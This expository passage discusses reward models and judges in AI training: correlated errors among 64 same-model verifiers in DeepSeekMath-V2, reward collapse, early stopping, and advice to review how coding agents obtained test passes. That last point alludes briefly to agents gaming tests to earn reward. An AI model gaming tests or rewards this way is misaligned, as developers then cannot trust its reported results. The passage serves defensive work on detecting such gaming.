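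Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In its most intensive searches, DeepSeekMath-V2 accepted a proof only after 64 assessments found no flaw. If each had an independent 10% chance of noticing a flaw, all 64 would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But all 64 came from the same model, so a flaw that the model cannot recognize would pass every time. Judges built from different models and training data would be less likely to miss the same flaws.

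Stopping early requires an independent measure of quality, because the reward doesn't show when quality starts to fall. It also recovers only part of the loss. The best checkpoint from the run with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge avoided the later collapse but was still 1.7 points behind the run with the original judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tracking how closely the reward agrees with a separate measure, not just whether the reward is rising. Developers who have replaced the tests with a judge can run tests on a small sample of rollouts during training. If the tests are the reward, developers need other evidence, such as new tests and a regular review of how agents obtained their passes.
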